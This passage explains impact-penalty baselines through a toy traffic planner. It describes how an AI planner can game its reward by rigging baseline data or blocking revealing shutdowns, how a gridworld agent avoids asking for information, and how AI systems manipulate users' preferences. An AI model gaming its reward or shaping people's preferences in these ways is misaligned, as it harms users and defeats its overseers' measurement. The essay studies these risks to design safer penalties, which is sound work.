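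In this invented example, the company starts with the correct baseline of 700, and each update moves the baseline halfway to the observed 900.

| Updates so far | Cars on the lane | Baseline | Measured impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 700 | 200 |
| 1 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 850 | 50 |
| 3 | 900 | 875 | 25 |

After k updates the measured impact is 200/2ᵏ, which is less than one car after eight updates. Traffic has not changed, and the true impact is still 200. Smaller updates only slow this decline. If each one moved the baseline a tenth of the way, the measured impact would still fall by about 90% after 22 updates.

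Updating the baseline can also hide an impact that keeps growing. Suppose the baseline starts out equal to the count, the planner adds 20 cars between updates, and each update still closes half the gap between the baseline and the count. The measured impact approaches 40 cars just before each update and 20 just after. It never exceeds 40 cars, even though the planner has added 1,000 after 50 updates.

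Preferences can follow the same pattern. In a toy example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially wants it never to show them, but once he has seen them, he wants it always to show them. A developer who asked Bob again then would get data showing that he approved of the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues therefore warn that periodic retraining may not be enough to undo such a change.

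### Can an AI gain by shifting its own baseline?

The same updates give a planner that maximises long-term reward a reason to shift the data. Suppose it earns 150 points per period by adding 200 cars, and the baseline moves as in the table. The penalty is 200 points in the first period, then 100, 50 and 25, so the planner's total reward in each period is

−50, 50, 100, 125.

Over four periods, the planner gains 225 points. Leaving the lane alone would earn 0, and adding the cars under a fixed baseline of 700 would lose 200. The planner doesn't need access to the company's computers to raise the baseline. If the company estimated it only from traffic on the first Monday of each month, the planner could send extra cars down the lane on those days.

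A planner that maximised only the current period's reward would avoid the initial loss. But Carroll and colleagues show that a short horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people, because some influence increases reward immediately. The baseline would also drift if the planner changed traffic for any other reason.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Its results apply here because each possible baseline gives a different penalised reward, so learning the baseline means learning part of the reward function. The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that the process is expected to produce. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent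 can discover but not alter.

In a small gridworld used to test these ideas, an agent can ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each move costs 0.1. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The ordinary agent learned not to ask. This kept it officially uncertain about which reward function was correct, so it received half credit for the money, for a nominal total of 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it earned −0.1. An agent that used the answer its mother would have given under a fixed default policy took the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

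Similarly, suppose a company uses a baseline of 800 until it has data from a citywide shutdown, and a long shutdown would reveal that the true value is 700. A planner that could affect when shutdowns happen would gain by preventing one. The gridworld agents were simple programs that knew how their choices affected the learning process, so the experiment shows that the incentive can exist, but not how often deployed systems act on it.

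An agent may be able to manipulate a baseline estimate even if the estimate is right on average. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that losing earns the reward. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one the agent wants to win, so the expected reward function is unchanged. The agent reverses the rule because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

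### Protecting the baseline data

Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an agent. The first tells it to maximise the reward function that was put in an envelope an hour ago, which it can't change. The second tells it to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour, so the agent can write its own. The third tells it to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can't influence that one either, because it learns nothing about what that function would have been by writing its own.

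These instructions correspond to a baseline frozen before launch, a baseline estimated from current logs, and the never-deployed world. Using the never-deployed world removes the incentive by definition, but someone still has to work out what would have been in the missing message. The gridworld agent could work this out because the researchers gave it the set of possible environments and their probabilities.

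Freezing the pre-launch data protects them from the planner's influence, provided it had not already affected them during testing. But the frozen data go out of date. If the lane would have gained 50 cars a year without the planner, a baseline frozen at 600 is 100 cars too low after two years and 500 too low after ten. The planner's reward for keeping ordinary traffic off the lane therefore grows every year. Freezing the earlier trend instead, which gives 686 after two years, may only delay the problem. When the baseline describes preferences, freezing it can keep people from outgrowing them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences once, when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns even if he would later have come to question them.

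A protected holdout reflects outside changes, but its members go without the product and are still exposed to spillovers. With the holdout's baseline of 800, adding 200 cars earns the planner 150 points and incurs a penalty of only 100, so the spillover biases the estimate and gives the harmful policy a net gain. Hiding who is in the holdout would keep the planner from targeting those drivers, but they would still encounter the extra cars. Placing the holdout in separate towns would prevent this spillover, but everyone living there would have to go without the planner.

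The company can also have someone outside the AI calculate the baseline. In Armstrong and Levinstein's original proposal, the AI computes its own penalty from its own probability estimates, and they worry about what would happen if the AI modified the part that produces those estimates. Naiff and Goel point out that such an AI has an incentive to change its model of the world until its impact appears low. They say the literature on this problem is lacking.

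A separate estimator removes that route, but it doesn't help if it relies on traffic counts that the planner has shifted. It needs data that the planner can't affect. For example, suppose that before the launch, each 1,000 new jobs at a nearby factory brought 20 more cars to the lane. If the factory has since added 4,500 jobs, the estimated baseline is 600 + 90 = 690 cars. This method assumes that the relationship between jobs and traffic stays fixed, so the estimate becomes outdated if workers start to commute differently. It also ignores everything else that affects the lane, and it stops being independent of the planner if the planner's routes influence where the factory hires.

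### Comparing probabilities instead of histories

Chance is another source of error. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins by a single vote. Comparing this outcome with the one history in which the AI was off would show a large impact, although many trivial events could have had the same effect.

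Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose comparing probabilities. They describe each world w by a list of broad measurements, V_w, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices in Shanghai. One version of the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|,

where X means that the AI came on and ¬X that it did not. A chance event that is equally likely either way adds nothing to R.

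Suppose heavy rain brings 300 extra cars to the lane on one day in ten. The planner has no effect on traffic, except that its tiny disturbances to the air eventually change which days have heavy rain. If rain is independent in the histories with and without the planner, exactly one of them has heavy rain on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of days. Comparing the histories day by day gives an average impact of 0.18 × 300 = 54 cars. Comparing probabilities gives zero, because heavy rain is equally likely in both.

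Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 to keep an impact penalty from applying to almost every action because of chaotic effects. To their knowledge, nobody had yet implemented it as a concrete penalty.

The method still requires the distribution without the AI, P(V_w | ¬X), which Armstrong and Levinstein take from a prior. Suppose daily counts on the lane follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60. With the planner, the average is 900 and the count exceeds 800 on about 95% of days. Without the planner, it would exceed 800 on about 2% of days if the average were 680, and on 50% if the average were 800, so the difference in probability is 0.93 or 0.45, depending on the same unknown baseline as before.

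People's reactions to the AI's absence can also distort that distribution. The blog post *humans get different counterfactuals* considers an AI that fails to start because of an extremely unlikely event. People might behave strangely because they conclude that all their models of the world were wrong. The post proposes adding an earlier stage that blocks the starting signal 1% of the time, so that nobody can tell which stage blocked it. If the chance of the rare event is one in a million, people who see the AI fail to start can be about 99.99% sure that the ordinary 1% failure was responsible. They would also have had reason to plan for that failure. This could make the comparison world more normal, but the AI would still have to predict what people do there.

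### Recent impact penalties

Little of the 2025 and 2026 work on impact penalties estimates a baseline from human data. The closest earlier attempt is the penalised recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained in 2022, but its users were simulated.

Recent methods mostly specify the baseline directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action a in state s by

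Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

Each Qᵢ measures how well the agent could pursue some other goal after the action, and a₀ is a baseline action the designer chooses. The penalty compares two predictions from the same starting point, so any error that affects both equally cancels out. But as with any stepwise baseline, the starting point already includes the agent's past effects.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a penalty on language-model agents for doing favours that harm an absent team. Among favours designed as traps, the penalty reduced the share that caused harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about downstream errors worked better. Its more detailed form reduced harm to 20.7% and raised the share of favours granted to 87%. Both methods address a harm that the researchers could specify in advance,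 so neither needed an estimate of what people would have done without the agents.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that comes closer to a human baseline. In it, an agent can hand any decision over to a person, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. For the planner, this would mean letting every driver choose the route, and the company would again need to know what the drivers would choose.

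Naiff and Goel leave open whether an AI could learn a measure of impact from human data, and suggest training a model on people's ratings of how large an action's effects are. Such ratings could help a designer decide how much 200 extra cars matter. But a rater who sees 900 cars on the lane can't tell how many the planner brought.
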